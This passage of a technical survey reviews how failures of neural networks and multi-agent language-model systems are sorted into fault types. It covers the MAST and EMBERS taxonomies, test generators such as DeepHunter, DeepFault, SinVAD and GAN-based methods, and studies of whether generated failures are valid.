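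Someone has to choose the ranges, and a poor choice can create failures, as the missing straight-ahead category did in the gaze network that Fahmy and colleagues studied. Angles also don't show how serious an error is. On a wide, straight road, a car can correct a small error a moment later, while the same error in a tight bend may take it out of its lane. In a simulator, each angle changes the next picture the network receives, so it makes more sense to treat a whole stretch of driving as one failure and to sort these failures by circumstances, such as a bend or low sun. Engineers can easily understand and reproduce these types. However, "fails in bends with low sun" describes where the network fails, and the cause could be the glare, the bend or a lack of training pictures with both.

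### Teams of language models

A language model's answer can be wrong in many ways, and a system built from several models can fail in still more. In a multi-agent system, each agent is a language model with its own role, such as planner, programmer or checker, and the agents exchange messages until one delivers a result. Reviewers can read the system's full trace, which records the agents' messages and actions.

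Cemri and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?*, built a taxonomy called MAST from a close study of 150 traces. It has 14 kinds of failure in three groups, and the kappa between annotators was 0.88, which is high. They then used a language model as a judge to sort failures on a larger scale, and published more than 1,600 annotated traces from seven systems. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives each group's share of the failures in an analysis of over 200 traces. Problems in the specification, such as an agent disobeying the task description, made up 42%. Misalignment between agents, such as ignoring another agent's input or not asking for clarification, made up 37%, and poor checking of the result made up 21%.

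Later groups that borrowed or extended these categories found it harder to agree. For *Repair or Resample?* (2026), three annotators with backgrounds in software engineering practised on examples with reference answers, then sorted failures into just four categories taken from MAST. Their kappa for the main category was 0.62. They agreed better on where the failure occurred, with all three picking the same step in 74% of cases and at least two doing so in 96%. In *The Collaboration Tax* (2026), four experts reached a kappa of only 0.40 on a category that covers failures such as stating a count without confirming it. *MAESTRO* (2026) found that several language models used as judges also disagreed about the detailed cause of the same failures. These studies used different traces and categories, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but a kappa of 0.88 among a taxonomy's developers doesn't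 guarantee that others will apply it as consistently.

Assigning a type is difficult partly because one run can go wrong in several ways, so *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) allows several labels per run. This is more accurate than using a single label, but the shares of each type no longer add up to 100%, and it is harder to decide which problem to fix first.

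A taxonomy also depends on which systems its reviewers read. Cemri and colleagues studied agents that share a workspace. *Why Do Agent Teams Fail Across Boundaries?* (2026) reports that when each agent keeps private records, MAST's categories for losing the conversation history, restarting the conversation and repeating steps no longer apply. New failures appear, such as never discovering that another agent has a needed skill. *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of forecasting agents that settled on a middle value, a failure that does not fit neatly into any of MAST's 14 categories. *How Do LLMs Fail In Agentic Scenarios?* (2025) covers 900 runs and identifies four patterns, including acting before checking the facts and replacing a missing item with a plausible substitute. These taxonomies sort different failures at different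 levels of detail, so a count of failure types means little without the name of the taxonomy.

### From defect types to new tests

*EMBERS* used its taxonomy to produce tests, whereas most of the others only describe faults. It studied deep research systems, which answer difficult questions by breaking them into subquestions, searching the web and combining what they find. The researchers drew a random sample of 384 runs with wrong answers from 1,932 runs of three systems, and looked in each for the earliest error that the system never corrected. If a system misidentified a person in its first subquestion and then searched for facts about the wrong person, they attributed the wrong answer to that subquestion.

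Two members of the team first read the same 100 runs and refined their categories until they agreed. They then split the other 284 between them, so for most runs only one person chose the type. The team reports a kappa of 0.83, but for a different task, which was judging the generated tests. Their nine defect types, and the way EMBERS tries to provoke each, are as follows:

| Stage | Defect type | Share | What EMBERS does to the input |
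|---|---|---|---|
| Subquestions | The system misreads ambiguous wording | 18.8% | Rephrases dates or relations so that they are easy to misread |
| Subquestions | It drops a necessary condition | 18.5% | Makes a condition less explicit |
| Subquestions | It overlooks an essential clue | 17.4% | Adds true but irrelevant background |
| Subquestions | It can't identify something from an indirect description | 10.9% | Replaces a name with an indirect description |
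| Search | It can't read a relevant web page | 11.2% | Nothing, since the cause lies outside the system |
| Search | Its results depend on the wording of the query | 5.7% | Adds unrelated words, or makes the query colloquial |
| Search | A popular related topic distracts it | 4.7% | Adds such a topic to the query |
| Search | A translation misleads it | 2.6% | Uses other translations or mixes languages |
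| Final reasoning | It finds the facts but gets a simple operation wrong | 10.2% | Adds a step of counting, ordering or arithmetic |

EMBERS starts from questions that a system has answered correctly in all three of three attempts. It randomly chooses whether to alter the question or one of the searches made while answering it, picks a suitable rule, and has a language model make the change while checking facts on the web. The correct answer should stay the same. If the system now answers incorrectly, EMBERS records a failure.

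Over 16 combinations of system, model and question set, with 24 hours for each, EMBERS found 8,340 failing inputs. That was 3.21 times as many as DR-Arena, the better of two existing methods, and 7.87 times as many as the other, which only paraphrases questions. EMBERS also ran 3.11 times as many tests as DR-Arena and 4.45 times as many as the paraphrasing method, so its failure rate per test was about the same as DR-Arena's and about 1.8 times that of paraphrasing. The comparison with DR-Arena is less informative because human reviewers judged that most of its questions no longer asked for the same thing as the originals. Paraphrasing keeps the meaning almost perfectly, so the comparison with it is better evidence that knowledge of the defect types helps, though EMBERS and the paraphrasing method differ in other ways too.

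The nine types did not predict very well which tests would make the systems fail. Translation problems caused only 2.6% of the failures in the original sample, yet altering translations caused failures more often than adding popular topics or unrelated words did. A type's share of a sample depends on how often ordinary questions create the conditions for it, so a rare type can still be a serious weakness. The most productive rule, which makes a question's conditions less explicit, caused a failure 66% of the time, compared with 21% for adding unrelated words. However, some of the questions altered by that rule may have lost a clue needed to answer them.

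The tests were also useful for training. After further training on runs that EMBERS had produced, one system answered 54.5% of a set of English questions correctly in all three attempts, up from 48.5%, and its score on a Chinese version rose from 60.4% to 69.6%. The team did not measure which of the nine defects had become rarer, so these gains don't show that the types correspond to separate weaknesses. EMBERS uses the rule that produced a failure as a proxy for the type of defect, and its developers concede that different rules may expose the same defect.

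### Names and causes

Reviewers' categories are the easiest fault types to act on, and they are worth the labour when failures are few or expensive, or when the system produces a trace that reviewers can read. A developer who learns that a research system drops conditions from questions can add a step that compares each subquestion with the original. Being told to reduce cluster 17 is much less helpful. But a category's name can suggest the wrong fix, as it did with TIDE's localisation errors, because reviewers see the symptom and infer the cause.

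Some researchers therefore record where a run went wrong before, or instead of, classifying the mistake. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (2025), three experts marked the agent most responsible for each failure and the step at which it made the decisive error. They discussed every case that any of them was unsure about until they agreed. *Silent Failure in LLM Agent Systems* describes another taxonomy from 2026, which sorts failures by the layer of the surrounding software that an engineer would repair.

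A reviewer's judgment about where a fault lies is still an opinion until somebody tests it, and such tests are easier to run on agents than on image classifiers. EMBERS can stop a run at a chosen search, alter the query and let the system continue. The same technique could replace a faulty subquestion with a correct one. If the system then answered correctly in most of several repeated runs, while unaltered reruns kept failing, that would support the reviewer's diagnosis. EMBERS did not try this, and it notes that without such interventions its attributions remain observations.

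## Which fault types each test generator finds

EMBERS starts from a list of defects and uses a rule written to provoke each one. Most generators for image classifiers instead start from a way of altering images, and testers collect whatever failures it causes. A generator that only adds faint noise will never reveal that a network mistakes closed-top 4s for 9s, because it never closes the top of a 4. The alteration therefore limits which weaknesses a generator can find, and the seeds, settings and running time also affect which of those it does find.

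*Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (Guo, Tao and colleagues, 2025) lists 36 coverage-guided generators and groups them by how they alter inputs. Fifteen follow gradients, eleven search by trial and error, seven apply ready-made transformations such as blur, and three use a generative model.

### Small changes to pixels

A program can calculate whether making each pixel of an image slightly brighter would raise or lower the network's loss. Training uses the same calculation to adjust the weights, but here the weights stay fixed and the image changes. The best-known method, projected gradient descent (PGD), repeats two steps. It moves every pixel a little in the direction that raises the loss, then pulls back any pixel that has moved too far from its original value.

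Dunn and colleagues describe two common ways to limit how far a test image may differ from the original. One limits the largest change to any single pixel. The other limits the total length of the change, √Σp², where p is the change to each pixel. Suppose brightness runs from 0 to 1 and no pixel of a 28 by 28 digit may change by more than 0.1. Changing all 784 pixels by 0.1 is allowed and has a total length of 2.8. Turning six black pixels white to close the top of a 4 has a length of only 2.4, but it isn't allowed because each of the six changes by 1. Under a limit like this, PGD can expose a network that reacts to faint patterns people barely notice, but it can't test how the network handles closed tops or thin strokes.

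Some gradient methods have a second objective. According to Guo and colleagues, DeepXplore alters an image until one of several networks disagrees with the others, while also pushing inactive neurons above a threshold. It counts the disagreement as a failure, so nobody has to label the image, but it misses any mistake that all the networks make in the same way.

### Fuzzing guided by neuron coverage

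Fuzzing means running a program on huge numbers of automatically altered inputs. *DeepHunter* (2018) adapted it to neural networks. The procedure is roughly this:

1. Put correctly classified images in a queue.
2. Pick an image, giving those already picked many times a lower chance.
3. Shift, rotate, blur or brighten it, and discard the result if too many pixels have changed by too much.
4. Run the network on the result, and record a failure if the label changes.
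5. Otherwise, add the altered image to the queue if it makes the neurons behave in a way that no earlier image did.

In step 2, the chance is 1 − g/γ or a fixed minimum, whichever is higher, where g is the number of times the fuzzer has picked the image and γ is a constant. If γ is 20 and the minimum is 0.2, an image picked 5 times has a chance of 0.75, and one picked 16 times or more has a chance of 0.2. In step 5, one common criterion divides the range of values each neuron took during training into sections. If a neuron ranged from 0 to 10 and there are five sections, earlier tests with values of 1.2 and 3.5 have covered two of them. A new image that produces 7.1 covers a third section, so the fuzzer keeps it.

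Coverage only decides which altered images the fuzzer alters again. The faults the fuzzer can reveal depend on its list of transformations, so DeepHunter can find that a network fails on dark or tilted images but not that it recognises wolves by the snow behind them. Coverage can also stop increasing before the fuzzer finds any failures. In one of *DeepHunter*'s experiments, on a ResNet-20 network, the fuzzer used the simplest criterion, which counts a neuron as covered once it has passed a threshold. After 24 batches no new image added coverage, and the fuzzer stopped without finding a failure.

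Shifting an image of a digit by two pixels turns many pixels from black to white, which exceeds most limits on pixel changes, but a person still sees the same digit. *Rethinking Diversity in Deep Neural Network Testing* argues that testers should treat small distortions and natural transformations separately, because they differ mathematically even though neither changes what people see. Guo and colleagues list transformations that fuzzers use for other kinds of data, including replacing words with synonyms, changing the speed of a recording, and adding source code statements that never run.

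### Exciting suspicious neurons

Programmers sometimes look for a bug by checking which lines of code run mostly in failing tests. DeepFault applies this idea to neurons, as Mzoughi, Haj Yahmed and colleagues (2025) explain in *Towards Assessing Deep Learning Test Input Generators*. It records which neurons are active on images the network gets wrong and on images it gets right, then gives each neuron a suspiciousness score. One of its three formulas, called Ochiai, is

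score = a_f / √(F × (a_f + a_p)),

where F is the number of failing images, a_f the number of those on which the neuron is active, and a_p the number of correctly classified images on which it is active. Suppose there are 100 failures. A neuron that is active on 60 of them and on 40 correct images scores 60 / √(100 × 100), or 0.6. A neuron that is active on 60 failures and 840 correct images scores only 0.2. DeepFault then changes the pixels of a correctly classified image, within a per-pixel limit, so as to excite the most suspicious neurons.

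DeepFault scores neurons using failures the tester already has, so it targets known weaknesses. If most of those failures are thin 7s, the neurons it scores as suspicious are probably ones that respond to thin 7s. But DeepFault only makes faint pixel changes, so it can excite those neurons without producing a thin 7. A failure found this way might come from the same fault as the thin 7s, or it might only show that noise can excite the same neurons.

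### Searching inside a generative model

SinVAD uses a variational autoencoder, a pair of networks in which one compresses an image into a short list of numbers and the other turns such a list back into an image. Once the pair is trained on digits, most lists close to a real digit's list also produce images that look like digits. SinVAD searches these lists for one whose image makes the tested classifier fail. A small change to the list can thicken or tilt a whole stroke, which is ruled out in methods that limit how much pixels can change.

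AdvGAN also uses a generative model, but its generator only learns to produce a faint pattern to add to an existing image. It can therefore find the same kinds of weaknesses as small pixel changes, although Mzoughi and colleagues group it with SinVAD.

Dunn and colleagues use a generative adversarial network (GAN), in which two networks train against each other. One generates images, and the other learns to tell them from real photographs. Given random numbers and the label "palace", their 18-layer image generator produces a new image of a palace, so the test starts with a known label and needs no existing photograph. The early layers mostly control large features such as the position of objects, and the later ones control materials, edges and colours.

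The method adds an adjustment to the outputs of the first six layers. The adjustment starts at zero, and the program changes it step by step, following the gradient, to reduce

L = max f_y − f_t + c,

where f_t is the classifier's confidence in a chosen wrong label, max f_y is its highest confidence in any other label, and c is a margin. Suppose the chosen wrong label is "castle" and c is 0.1. If the classifier gives 0.7 to palace and 0.2 to castle, L is 0.6. If the adjusted picture gets 0.35 for palace and 0.6 for castle, L is −0.15, and the program stops and records a failure. A test takes about 0.8 minutes. The method can vary whatever the picture-maker has learned to vary, which doesn't include everything in the world, since GANs are known to leave out parts of their training data.

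### Biases planted on purpose

To check whether their method reveals weaknesses of this visible kind, Dunn and colleagues trained classifiers that had them. They trained each classifier on several hundred hand-picked images in which an irrelevant feature predicted the label. For one classifier, the images showed palaces only under clear skies and castles only under cloudy ones. The researchers confirmed on held-out images that each classifier had learned its bias, then generated 200 tests for it, half in each direction between the two labels. They compared every test with its starting picture by eye and counted those in which the irrelevant feature had changed to match the new label, for example a palace that was classified as a castle after its sky became cloudy.

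| First class → second class | Planted bias | Tests showing it, first → second | Tests showing it, second → first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alp → volcano | High or low colour saturation | 94% | 88% |
| Palace → castle | Clear or cloudy sky | 67% | 73% |
| Wolf → husky | Snow or grass | 68% | 36% |
| Orange → lemon | Leaves or no leaves | 69% | 11% |
| Screen → monitor | Switched on or off | 48% | 32% |
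| German shepherd → golden retriever | Tongue in or out | 25% | 34% |
| Coffee mug → cup | Handle on the right or left | 15% | 16% |
| Screwdriver → ballpoint pen | Direction of the slope | 21% | 9% |

Dunn and colleagues suggest that the figures may be low because a classifier learned another shortcut that occurred alongside the planted one, or because the image generator is bad at making the required change. The generator can remove leaves from around an orange but seldom draws lemons among leaves, which probably explains the 11%.

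The researchers based their 0% figure for earlier methods on an argument rather than an experiment. The argument is sound for faint pixel changes, which can't make a clear sky cloudy. A tester who already suspected the sky could write a transformation that adds clouds. The GAN method doesn't require that suspicion, but someone still has to notice the pattern in the results. The researchers knew what to look for. A tester who didn't might well notice that the sky clouds over in two thirds of the tests, but would probably miss a mug handle that changes sides in 15% of them.

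There is also no comparable percentage for an unbiased classifier, which would show some of the same pattern if castles tend to have cloudier skies in ordinary photographs. The researchers also ran the method on EfficientNet-B4, then among the most accurate classifiers, with the same eight pairs of classes. It produced at least 200 failures for every pair, and they report that these had no such simple explanation. So the method reveals planted biases fairly well, but in a strong classifier it mostly produced failures with no simple explanation.

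### Failures that adversarial training leaves in place

When two generators make a network fail on different images, the same fault may still cause both sets of failures. Dunn and colleagues tested this by repairing the network with adversarial training. This method adds the worst pixel changes it can find to the training images, which makes a network much less sensitive to them. If GAN tests and pixel tests exposed the same faults, this training should help about equally with both.

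They made tests of both kinds for two ordinary classifiers, EfficientNet-B4 and ResNet-50. They then ran all the tests on two classifiers that had undergone adversarial training, one against changes of limited total length and one against changes of limited size per pixel. These are the shares that the two classifiers got right:

| Tests made for | Adversarial training against | Pixel tests | GAN tests |
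|---|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | Limited total length | 56% | 27% |
| EfficientNet-B4 | Limited change per pixel | 53% | 24% |
| ResNet-50 | Limited total length | 36% | 25% |
| ResNet-50 | Limited change per pixel | 32% | 22% |

Far more of the GAN failures persisted, at least for EfficientNet. Some of the gap may come from bad tests, since only about 80% of GAN-generated pictures keep their label. If the classifiers matched the intended label on none of the other 20%, EfficientNet's 27% overall would mean about 34% on the valid tests, still far below the 56% for pixel tests. The gap for ResNet-50 is less certain, because the same correction raises its 25% to about 31%, against 36% for pixel tests.

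More importantly, the published comparison doesn't include the two classifiers' accuracy on the GAN's pictures before any adjustment. If the classifiers already did poorly on these pictures, some of the failures in the last column have nothing to do with the adjustment. The result is decent evidence that the two methods expose different weaknesses, and it is probably right for EfficientNet, but it doesn't show how different those weaknesses are.

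### Four generators compared

Mzoughi and colleagues ran DeepHunter, DeepFault, AdvGAN and SinVAD on MNIST with LeNet-5, CIFAR-10 with VGG-16, and ImageNet with EfficientNet-B3. For each pair they took 1,000 correctly classified images, split them into ten groups of 100 and treated each group as a separate experiment. DeepHunter's results are averages over six coverage criteria, and DeepFault's are averages over its three formulas. "Seeds broken" is the share of starting images for which a generator produced at least one failure. "Tests failing" is the share of all generated images that the network got wrong.

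| Generator | Data set | Seeds broken | Tests failing | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepHunter | MNIST | 71.4% | 38.2% | 2.15 |
| DeepHunter | CIFAR-10 | 72.0% | 6.0% | 46 |
| DeepHunter | ImageNet | 34.0% | 2.3% | 1,080 |
| DeepFault | MNIST | 1.0% | 1.0% | 0.18 |
| DeepFault | CIFAR-10 | 90.0% | 90.0% | 0.97 |
| DeepFault | ImageNet | 42.6% | 42.6% | 743 |
| AdvGAN | MNIST | 99.1% | 99.1% | 15.6 |
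| AdvGAN | CIFAR-10 | 83.8% | 83.8% | 25.2 |
| AdvGAN | ImageNet | 32.0% | 32.0% | 60 |
| SinVAD | MNIST | 89.0% | 89.0% | 57.6 |
| SinVAD | CIFAR-10 | 52.3% | 80.2% | 87 |
| SinVAD | ImageNet | 100% | 100% | 540 |

SinVAD's perfect score on ImageNet is meaningless because its autoencoder couldn't handle images of that size and produced invalid ones, some of them plain black. The strangest of the other results is DeepFault's jump from 1% on MNIST to 90% on CIFAR-10. Mzoughi and colleagues suggest that its strategy doesn't suit simple images, but they also found that DeepFault's changes were much smaller on MNIST, with an average size of 0.13 by their measure, compared with 7.85 on CIFAR-10. They ran each tool only with its default settings, so the 1% may be due more to the default step size than to DeepFault's focus on suspicious neurons.

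The ranking also depends on the time budget. AdvGAN broke the largest share of MNIST seeds, but at these speeds it would process about 230 images in an hour and break nearly all of them, while DeepHunter would process about 1,700 and break about 1,200. On ImageNet, AdvGAN would break more, about 19 seeds an hour to DeepHunter's one. These estimates slightly underrate AdvGAN and SinVAD, which train a generative model, because a long run could spread the training time over many images.

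The comparison does not show which fault types the generators found. The study measures diversity as the standard deviation of the size of the changes, so a generator that turns a hundred 4s into 9s with a hundred different amounts of noise would score well, while one that exposes ten separate weaknesses with changes of equal size would score zero.

### The effect of seeds, guidance and budget

Two fuzzers can find different failures because they alter images differently or because they spend their time on different seeds. *FuzzInsight* (Vekariya, Faghih and Pretschner, 2026) used the same list of image transformations, including fog, rain, blur and brightness changes, in 84 set-ups. These covered every combination of seven coverage criteria, three rules for picking seeds and four image data sets, and each ran for 15,000 rounds.

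The choice of criterion made little difference to the fuzzers' results. On CIFAR-100, fuzzing guided by the sections criterion described above covered 75.8% of the sections, while fuzzing guided by a much simpler criterion, the distance of an image's features from the centre of its class, covered 79.8%. The simple criterion took about two hours per data set on average, and the sections criterion took more than two days. Running every criterion for the same number of rounds therefore gives some 25 times as much computing time as others, although Vekariya and colleagues observed that coverage had levelled off by the end of the 15,000 rounds.

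They then retrained each network on the failures found under one criterion and tested it on failures found under the others. Average accuracy on these other failures rose from 2.8% to 80.4%, and the choice of criterion again hardly mattered. This suggests that, with the same transformations, different criteria reveal much the same weaknesses. In the GAN tests, by contrast, the kind of alteration differed, and a repair for one kind helped much less with the other.

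The 80.4% is probably too high, for the same reason as GIST's retraining results on changed pixels. Every set-up altered images from the same pool, so a network could train on a foggy copy of a traffic sign and then be tested on a blurred copy of it. Retraining hardly reduced accuracy on the original test images, partly because the seeds came from those images and the network trained on altered versions of many of them.

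The rule for picking seeds mattered far more than the criterion. TensorFuzz, an older fuzzer, chooses at random from a group of six images, five of which are the newest in the queue. It therefore keeps returning to descendants of the same few seeds, and only 7% of the available seeds led to any failure. With DeepHunter's rule, 65% of seeds led to failures, and with a new rule, which stops altering a seed once the fuzzer has altered it and its descendants 100 times, 78% did. On CIFAR-100, retraining on failures found with the new rule raised accuracy on unseen failures by 84 percentage points, compared with 77 for DeepHunter's rule and 24 for TensorFuzz's. Retraining on TensorFuzz's failures also lowered accuracy on the original images by 43 points.

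A study that compares a fuzzer using TensorFuzz's rule with one using DeepHunter's could report a large difference that has nothing to do with how either fuzzer alters images. DeepHunter's rule and the new rule gave similar retraining gains on MNIST and traffic signs, and DeepHunter's was slightly ahead on house numbers, so the case for the new rule rests mainly on CIFAR-100. Vekariya and colleagues left sorting the failures into fault types for future work. Retraining gains are the closest thing in their results to a measure of whether two sets of failures share faults.

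### Borrowing tests made for another network

The network under test affects the result as well. Tambon and colleagues measured this effect with GIST, their method for reusing one network's tests on another. For each network under test, they counted how many of the failure clusters revealed by its own tests the borrowed tests also revealed:

coverage = (clusters that both sets reveal) / (clusters that the network's own tests reveal).

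If a network's own tests reveal ten clusters and the borrowed tests reveal six, four of which are among the ten, the coverage is 40%. The other two clusters do not count, so coverage measures how well borrowed tests replace new ones but not what they add.

Researchers trained ten copies of each of five network designs for CIFAR-10 photographs and did the same for film reviews. One test set made for a different network, chosen because that network resembled the one under test, covered about 20 to 45% of the fault types, and four sets together covered about 60 to 80%. Even with the same generator, task and seeds, tests made for one network miss most of the clusters that tests made for another network reveal. The true overlap may be larger, because clustering often splits one cause into several clusters, so two sets can reveal different clusters that share a cause.

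Most of the coverage comes from having more sets, and choosing them by resemblance adds less. For a DenseNet network tested with small pixel changes, four chosen sets covered 71.8% and four random ones 69.0%. For one PreResNet design, random sets did marginally better. The largest gain from choosing four sets was for XLNet, a language network, where chosen sets covered 76.8% and random ones 68.3%. The best rule for XLNet was to borrow sets from four different network designs, because reviews generated for networks of the same design tended to expose the same fault types.

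Reusing other networks' tests with GIST takes some preparation. For pixel changes, checking that resemblance between networks predicts coverage took around 10,000 seconds, mostly for clustering. Choosing test sets for a new network then takes seconds, whereas generating a new set took 2,000 to 8,000 seconds per network. GIST therefore starts to save time somewhere between the second and the fifth network, if the tester already has the other networks' tests and can accept missing at least a fifth of the fault types.

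GIST doesn't show whether pixel changes and GAN tests find the same fault types, because Tambon and colleagues clustered each generator's failures separately, so clusters with the same number don't correspond. A direct comparison would pool both generators' failures on one network, cluster them once, and count the clusters that contain failures of both kinds. Because GAN images look different from altered photographs, clustering by appearance might separate the two generators' failures even where the weakness is the same, so the comparison would need a safeguard against this. Retraining the network on one generator's failures from a mixed cluster and testing it on the other's would show whether they have more in common than appearance. Neither the GIST study nor those by Dunn and colleagues, Mzoughi and colleagues, and Vekariya and colleagues sorted two generators' failures with a single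 scheme.

### Many failures from few transformations

The failures that test generators produce far outnumber the weaknesses they reveal. Vekariya and colleagues collected 923,289 CIFAR-100 failures for retraining from at most 7,400 seed photographs. That is about 125 per photograph, and many of them must be the same picture with slightly different fog or brightness.

Most evaluations judge a test generator by how many failing inputs it produces. Of the studies that Guo and colleagues reviewed, 36 used the number or proportion of failing inputs. Nine looked at the diversity of the errors, three counted the seeds that led to a failure, and one related the number of errors to the number of transformations used to produce them.

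Counting the types of transformation that cause failures deserves more use. Suppose two fuzzers each find 1,000 failures in a digit classifier. With the first, 990 come from blurring and 10 from rotation. With the second, 250 each come from blurring, rotation, thinning the strokes and lowering the contrast. The failure counts are equal, but the first fuzzer has found little more than a weakness to blur, while the second has found four kinds of failure to investigate. Counting transformations is easy because the fuzzer applies them itself, and it requires no clustering settings. A developer can also act on a result like "fails when blurred".

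The count is only a proxy for faults, like the rules in EMBERS. Low contrast and thin strokes may both expose a network that ignores faint lines, which would be one fault counted twice. Blur may hurt 4s and 7s for separate reasons, in which case the count would miss one of the faults. This method also needs a generator that works from a list of named transformations, so it doesn't work for PGD, DeepFault or the GAN method, whose changes have no names. Somebody has to sort their failures afterwards, by label pair, by cluster or by eye.

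## Whether a generated failure is real

Sorting a reported failure into a fault type is wasted effort if the network's answer was right. Test generators alter a seed image and keep its label, but the alteration may make the image unrecognizable or turn it into something else. A mismatch between the label and the network's answer is then not evidence of a fault in the network.

### Two conditions

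A generated input is valid if it belongs to the task and the label inherited from its seed is still right (label preservation). For the first condition, Riccio and Tonella (2022), in *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs*, require that "a human can confidently assign a label taken from the input domain". A photograph of a car fails this condition for a classifier of animals. A square-root function can return an error for a negative number, but the classifier will label the car as some animal. Riccio and Tonella call an input valid if it meets the first condition alone, but "recognisable" is a clearer word for that.

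One house number from their experiment meets only the first condition. The seed showed a 5, SinVAD altered it, and people read the result as a 1. If the network also reads it as a 1, the generator records a 5 → 1 failure, although the network has made no mistake. If the same thing happens with fifty seeds, 5 → 1 may become the largest fault type in the tester's report. Clustering won't expose the problem, because fifty similar-looking 1s with the same two labels will form a tight cluster. If a developer then retrains the network on these images with the labels inherited from their seeds, the retraining teaches it to classify 1s as 5s.

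The generator also records other answers to the same image incorrectly. If the network answers 7, the mistake is real, but the generator records it as 5 → 7 instead of 1 → 7. If the network answers 5, the generator records a real failure as a pass.

### Asking people

Riccio and Tonella paid 220 crowdworkers to assess failures from five generators. DeepXplore and DLFuzz change pixels. SinVAD and Dunn and colleagues' Feature Perturbations work inside a generative model. DeepJanus turns a digit into a vector drawing, moves the strokes' control points, and converts the drawing back into pixels. Each generator made 100 failures for MNIST and 100 for SVHN's house numbers, always starting from a 5. All except DeepJanus also made 20 for ImageNet, always starting from a pizza. Two people chose a class for each image or marked it as not belonging to the task, and the researchers dropped the images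 on which the two disagreed. In the table, "label kept" is a share of the recognisable images.

| Generator | MNIST: recognisable | MNIST: label kept | SVHN: recognisable | SVHN: label kept | ImageNet: recognisable | ImageNet: label kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81% | 92% | 77% | 79% | 90% | 94% |
| DLFuzz | 100% | 99% | 96% | 50% | 100% | 95% |
| SinVAD | 100% | 58% | 90% | 9% | 60% | 83% |
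| Feature Perturbations | 99% | 54% | 81% | 46% | 100% | 100% |
| DeepJanus | 100% | 93% | 61% | 9% | – | – |

Multiplying the two shares gives roughly the proportion of real failures. By this estimate, about 61% of DeepXplore's 100 supposed failures on SVHN were real, compared with about 8% of SinVAD's 100.

DLFuzz's label-preservation rate of 50% on SVHN is odd, because it adds only slight noise and preserved the label of 99% of the recognisable MNIST digits. Such slight noise is very unlikely to have turned half of the house numbers into other digits. SVHN's pictures are small and sometimes include a neighbouring digit, so people probably misread some of the originals too. Asking people to label the unaltered seeds would show how many of the mismatches the generators caused.

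The shares of recognisable images are probably too high. The two people agreed on only 68 to 76% of the house numbers and on half of SinVAD's ImageNet pictures, and an image that two people disagree about is unlikely to be one that a person can label confidently. Counting the disputed pictures as unrecognisable would lower SinVAD's 60% on ImageNet to 30%. The results for label preservation also come from only one digit and one kind of food, and a 1 may be easier or harder than a 5 to turn into something else.

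### Automatic validators

Checking every image by hand defeats much of the purpose of generating tests, so researchers have built programs that try to automate the check. They usually use a variational autoencoder, the kind of model that SinVAD searches, trained on the same images as the network. The autoencoder compresses each image and then rebuilds it. It rebuilds images similar to its training data well and other images badly, so a large reconstruction error suggests that an image doesn't belong to the task.

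SelfOracle, a validator first developed for self-driving cars, sets the limit from the errors on the training images. The tester decides what share of the training images it may wrongly reject, and Riccio and Tonella chose 0.01%. In a made-up example where only one training digit in 10,000 has an error above 0.06, SelfOracle would reject an altered digit with an error of 0.09. A second validator, DAIV, also needs images that don't belong, such as clothing for a digit classifier, and picks the limit that best separates them from the valid ones.

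The validators matched people's judgement in 78% of cases overall, which Riccio and Tonella call a good match. SelfOracle scored 83% on MNIST and 76% on SVHN, and DAIV scored 67% and 70%. But people could recognise most of the images, so a validator that accepted everything would have scored about 96% on MNIST and 81% on SVHN, going by the published counts. The results are especially poor on MNIST, where both validators accepted all 19 images that people rejected, and SelfOracle rejected 60 digits that people could read. On ImageNet both validators accepted every image.

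These mistakes happen because the autoencoder measures how closely an image resembles the training images, while people look for meaning. MNIST digits have a black background, so a little grey noise raises the reconstruction error without making the digit harder to read. SelfOracle accepted only one of the black-and-white house numbers that DeepJanus generated, although people recognised 61% of them. On ImageNet, the autoencoder accepts too much, because the training photographs contain so many textures and edges that it can rebuild almost anything, including incoherent patchworks. Neither validator checks the second condition, so a clean 1 made from a 5 passes easily.

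A validator can do better if it also compares the altered image with its original. *Test Input Validation for Vision-based DL Systems* (Ghobari, Amini and colleagues, 2025) presents a validator that calculates 13 measures of how the two images differ and feeds them to a simple classifier. A person judges the image whenever the classifier's confidence is low. The researchers tested the validator on photographs of power equipment in South Korea, edited to simulate Canadian rain, fog and snow by a diffusion model (a generator that turns random noise into pictures step by step). Only 54.2% of the edited images were valid, even after the researchers dropped those on which two labellers disagreed. For a defect detector, label preservation means that a cracked insulator is still cracked in the edited version, and company experts checked this too.

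When people labelled 19.5% of the power-equipment images, 96% of the final judgements were correct. People had to label 48.8% of a set of altered CIFAR-10 photographs to reach the same figure. Both results count the human labels as correct by definition. The classifier's own accuracy on the remaining images works out at about 95% and 92%, respectively. That is a real improvement on the autoencoders, but it still takes a lot of labelling.

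### Failure rates and validity together

Newer generators produce much sharper pictures, so recognisability is less of a problem. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search inside autoencoders, GANs and diffusion models, and 364 people classified the resulting failures. The table covers the GANs and diffusion models at the larger of two step sizes. Each search began with 100 seeds and dropped those that the network got wrong.

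| Data set | Generator | Failures | Recognisable | Label kept | Real share of failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | GAN | 96 | 67 | 42 | 44% |
| MNIST | Diffusion | 87 | 35 | 12 | 14% |
| SVHN | GAN | 83 | 30 | 15 | 18% |
| SVHN | Diffusion | 95 | 22 | 4 | 4% |
| CIFAR-10 | GAN | 69 | 22 | 5 | 7% |
| CIFAR-10 | Diffusion | 87 | 54 | 37 | 43% |
| ImageNet, pizza | GAN | 99 | 86 | 44 | 44% |
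| ImageNet, pizza | Diffusion | 73 | 73 | 63 | 86% |

The shares of real failures are low estimates, because images on which two people disagreed count as unrecognisable. Even so, a tester who looked only at the number of failures would choose the worse generator for both house numbers (SVHN) and pizzas. Maryam and colleagues found no clear evidence that larger steps harm validity in general. On SVHN, though, the larger step raised the diffusion model's failures from 66 to 95 and cut the real failures from 15 to 4. On CIFAR-10, it raised the real failures from 29 to 37.

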